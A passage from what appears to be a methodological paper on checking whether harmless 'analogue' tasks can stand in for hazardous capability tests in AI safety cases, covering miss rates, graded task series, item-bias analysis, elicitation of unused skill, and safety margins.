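| 0.50 | 0.71 | 71 percent | 25 percent |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 44 percent | 14 percent |
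| 0.98 | 0.99 | 14 percent | 5 percent |

At the proposed threshold, a third of capable models would fail the analogue. The evaluator could lower the pass mark until only 5 percent of capable models failed, but then about 78 percent of incapable models would also pass, so the test would seldom provide reassurance.

The first row of the table is there because Vaccaro and colleagues give two different standards. They require an *R*² of 0.25 in their main text but recommend a minimum *correlation* of 0.25 in their appendix, which is an *R*² of only 0.06. Neither standard is strict enough for an inability argument.

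An analogue can also meet the threshold without measuring anything specific to the target. In Zhu's data, the simple average of ordinary benchmarks would easily have met it. A more useful requirement would be that, among models of similar strength, the analogue improves on the prediction from general benchmarks.

### A graded series toward the target

A *graded series* is a set of tasks that moves step by step from the analogue toward the target. Ideally, each step changes one thing, such as the vocabulary, the amount of specialist knowledge, or how much the solver must plan without help. Zhou and colleagues' scales could help, since each runs from 0 to 5 or more. For example, an evaluator might hold the reasoning demand at level 3 while raising the demand for biological knowledge from level 1 to level 4.

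Before testing begins, the evaluator and security specialists agree on when a task would become unsafe to run, and testing stops there. At each step before that point, the evaluator predicts the next set of scores, runs the task, and compares the results with the prediction. If the predictions stay accurate, the evaluator has some reason to trust one more prediction. If they suddenly fail, the evaluator knows which change was responsible and can expect more errors if the target task contains more of it.

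Small losses in correlation accumulate over a series of tasks. If each task correlates with the next at 0.9, and distant tasks are related only through the ones between them, the first and last of six tasks correlate at 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Under the table's assumptions, the miss rate rises from 14 percent after one step to 30 percent after five.

The losses may also be uneven. A series that ended with ordinary biology would have shown no decline for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

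### Item-bias analysis

A test can have a sensible total score and still contain misleading items. *Item-bias analysis*, which test designers call differential item functioning, checks whether groups of systems with equal general ability do equally well on each item. Suppose two groups of models both average 70 percent on a test, but 80 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second solve a particular item. Something other than general ability must affect performance on that item, perhaps a term that appeared only in the first group's training data.

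The most useful comparison for an analogue task is between general models and models with extra training in the target field. If the specialized models do unexpectedly badly on an item with altered content, the new content may be hiding their skill. Evaluators can try this comparison first in a harmless field.

The number of test items that favor one developer's models can depend on how researchers match the models. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 items from HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. When they matched models on estimated overall ability, 13 items favored one developer. Only one item did when they matched models separately on direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

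The overall score had mixed different things. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it memorized the text, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. But Stewart and colleagues caution that they estimated the separate abilities from the same items they were checking, which could hide real differences between developers. The same problem would affect an analogue task whose new content made every item harder for specialists. The specialists' total score would fall, the analysis would match them with weaker models, and no single item would stand out. Matching on outside benchmarks reduces this risk.

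Biased items do not always distort how a test ranks models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same general-knowledge questions in seven. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, they found that 48 percent of the mathematics items and 32 percent of the knowledge items were significantly easier or harder than in English. Yet when they selected half the items using results from one language, scores on that half ranked the models much as the full test did in another language, with a typical rank correlation of 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for general knowledge.

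All these models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models. Even if the models' ranking stays the same, that doesn't justify keeping the same pass mark, because every model's score may have fallen.

Pass marks based on human scores need a similar check. *Position* (2025) argues that a test can compare people with models only if its items measure the same thing in both. If an altered item confuses people but not models, or the reverse, the human baseline is too low or too high for judging models.

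### Missing skill or unused skill

Linguists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* applies this distinction to AI. A child who understands other people's beliefs may fail a test of that understanding because the question is confusingly worded. Similarly, a model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones.

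An evaluator can look for unused skill by repeating a failed test with one change at a time.

| Change | What a large gain suggests |
|---|---|
| Accept answers in any format | The format hid the skill |
| Name the method to use | The model knew the method but did not see that it applied |
| Allow tools and more time to reason | A user with the same resources could obtain the skill |
| Allow practice with feedback | The model can learn the task while someone is using it |
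| Fine-tune on harmless examples | The model had unused skill, or the examples taught it |

Evaluators who use fine-tuning to look for unused skill need a comparison model that they know lacks the skill. If the tested model's score rises from 20 to 70 percent after training on 100 examples, while the comparison model's rises from 20 to 30 percent, most of the tested model's gain probably came from skill it already had. If both scores rise to 70 percent, the examples probably taught the skill. The comparison is fair only if the two models learn equally fast in general. If anyone can download the tested model's weights, a skill this easy to teach is also a risk, because a user could run the same training.

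Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers decide on such variations in advance. Someone who tries many variations and reports only the failures could make almost any model look incapable. Their list of variations also includes the human participants' familiarity with the model, since people get more from a model once they have learned to use it.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether models can solve at least half of 250 school mathematics problems in Swahili, but treats Swahili as too dangerous to test. The analogue is the same problems in English. The two versions of each problem are isomorphs, since translation changes the wording but not the arithmetic. Because the Swahili problems are actually harmless, a colleague can test 100 models on them and keep the results sealed until the end.

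The evaluator first rates both tasks and notes that they require the same arithmetic but different language skills. The evaluator then runs a graded series of languages, from English through Spanish and Russian to Thai, and uses the results to fix a pass mark in English before seeing any Swahili scores. Item-bias analysis on the same languages identifies problems that become unusually hard in translation, which the evaluator can then reword or remove. In Dhar and colleagues' data, 63 percent of the mathematics items shifted between English and Swahili, one of the highest rates, so problems that worked well in Spanish might still work differently in Swahili.

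Models that fail in English are then tested again with flexible answer formats, hints and more room to reason. Finally, the colleague opens the Swahili results. These figures are invented.

| | Can do the Swahili problems | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in English | 38 | 30 |
| Fail in English | 2 | 30 |

The miss rate is 2 out of 40, or 5 percent, and the false alarm rate is 30 out of 60, or 50 percent. Of the 32 models that fail in English, only 2 (6 percent) can do the Swahili problems. If a similar model fails in English when tested with the same effort, the evaluator can therefore conclude that it very probably can't solve half the problems in Swahili. The evaluator can't conclude this about a model trained mainly on Swahili textbooks, because the sample contains no such models.

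Of the 68 models that pass, 38 (56 percent) can do the Swahili problems. A pass therefore means only that the evaluator can't rule out the ability. In a real case, the developer would add safeguards or ask for a test closer to the target.

If Swahili is instead the analogue and English the target, 30 of the 68 models that can do the English problems fail in Swahili, a miss rate of 44 percent. The correlation between passing one test and passing the other is 0.47 in both directions, an *R*² of 0.22. The proposed threshold would narrowly reject both analogues, although the English test misses few capable models and the Swahili test misses nearly half. A validation study should therefore report the miss rate as well as *R*².

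The 5 percent figure is uncertain. With 2 misses among 40 capable models, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, the evaluator would need at least 59 capable models with no misses, and more if many of the models are closely related.

### The step that nobody can sample freely

When the target task is truly hazardous, there are no withheld results to check the stand-in against. Every check above uses tasks that are safe to run, so the checks leave out the unsafe part, which may be the part that matters. This objection has no full answer, because no amount of harmless testing can show that the final step resembles the earlier ones.

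At present, opinion often takes the place of measurement. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of novices with AI completed the harmless laboratory tasks, compared with 5 percent of those without it. Under that assumption, the median forecast probability of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Most forecasters also thought that success at the harmless tasks would correlate with success at a complete hazardous procedure. They may be right, but nobody has published a measurement of that correlation, and most of the forecasters had overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the original trial.

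Authorized bodies can narrow the gap by testing models on tasks closer to the target under tight security. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep secure records of evaluation results and review study plans before data collection begins. An institute could publish the number of misses without describing the tasks. But the samples would be small. If five models were found capable of the hazardous task and all five had passed the analogue, the miss rate could still be as high as 45 percent. Restricted testing is therefore better at discrediting an analogue than at validating one, since even one or two clear misses among five capable models would discredit it.

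A *safety margin* means setting the pass mark well below the score at which danger is expected. The margin must be larger when the analogue predicts the target less well. Suppose the danger level is one standard deviation above the average target score, and the evaluator wants to be 95 percent sure that a model is below it. If the correlation is 0.9, the model can score up to 0.3 standard deviations above the average on the analogue, but if it is 0.5, the model must score at least 0.85 below the average, and most models would fail. The calculation assumes that the correlation measured on harmless targets still holds for the hazardous one.

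Evaluators can also use several dissimilar analogues, so that a capable model would go unnoticed only if it failed all of them. This would also help developers reach the high confidence that a safety case can require in each of its claims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-component part of an inability argument about cyberattacks. A developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each component to be 95 percent confident in all seven together. They suggest that several different lines of support for the same claim might make such confidence easier to reach.

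Dissimilar tasks can still share a weakness. Suppose 20 percent of capable models fail each of three analogues. If the errors are independent, only 0.8 percent fail all three. But if 5 percent of capable models are specialists that fail every harmless task, and the remaining errors are independent, 5.4 percent fail all three. Adding more analogues can never bring that below 5 percent.

Evaluators can look for this weakness in a harmless field by training a model narrowly on one subject, choosing several analogues for that subject, and checking whether the model fails them all. If it does, more analogues of the same kind would add little, and evaluators would need one that uses the vocabulary and methods the model was trained on.
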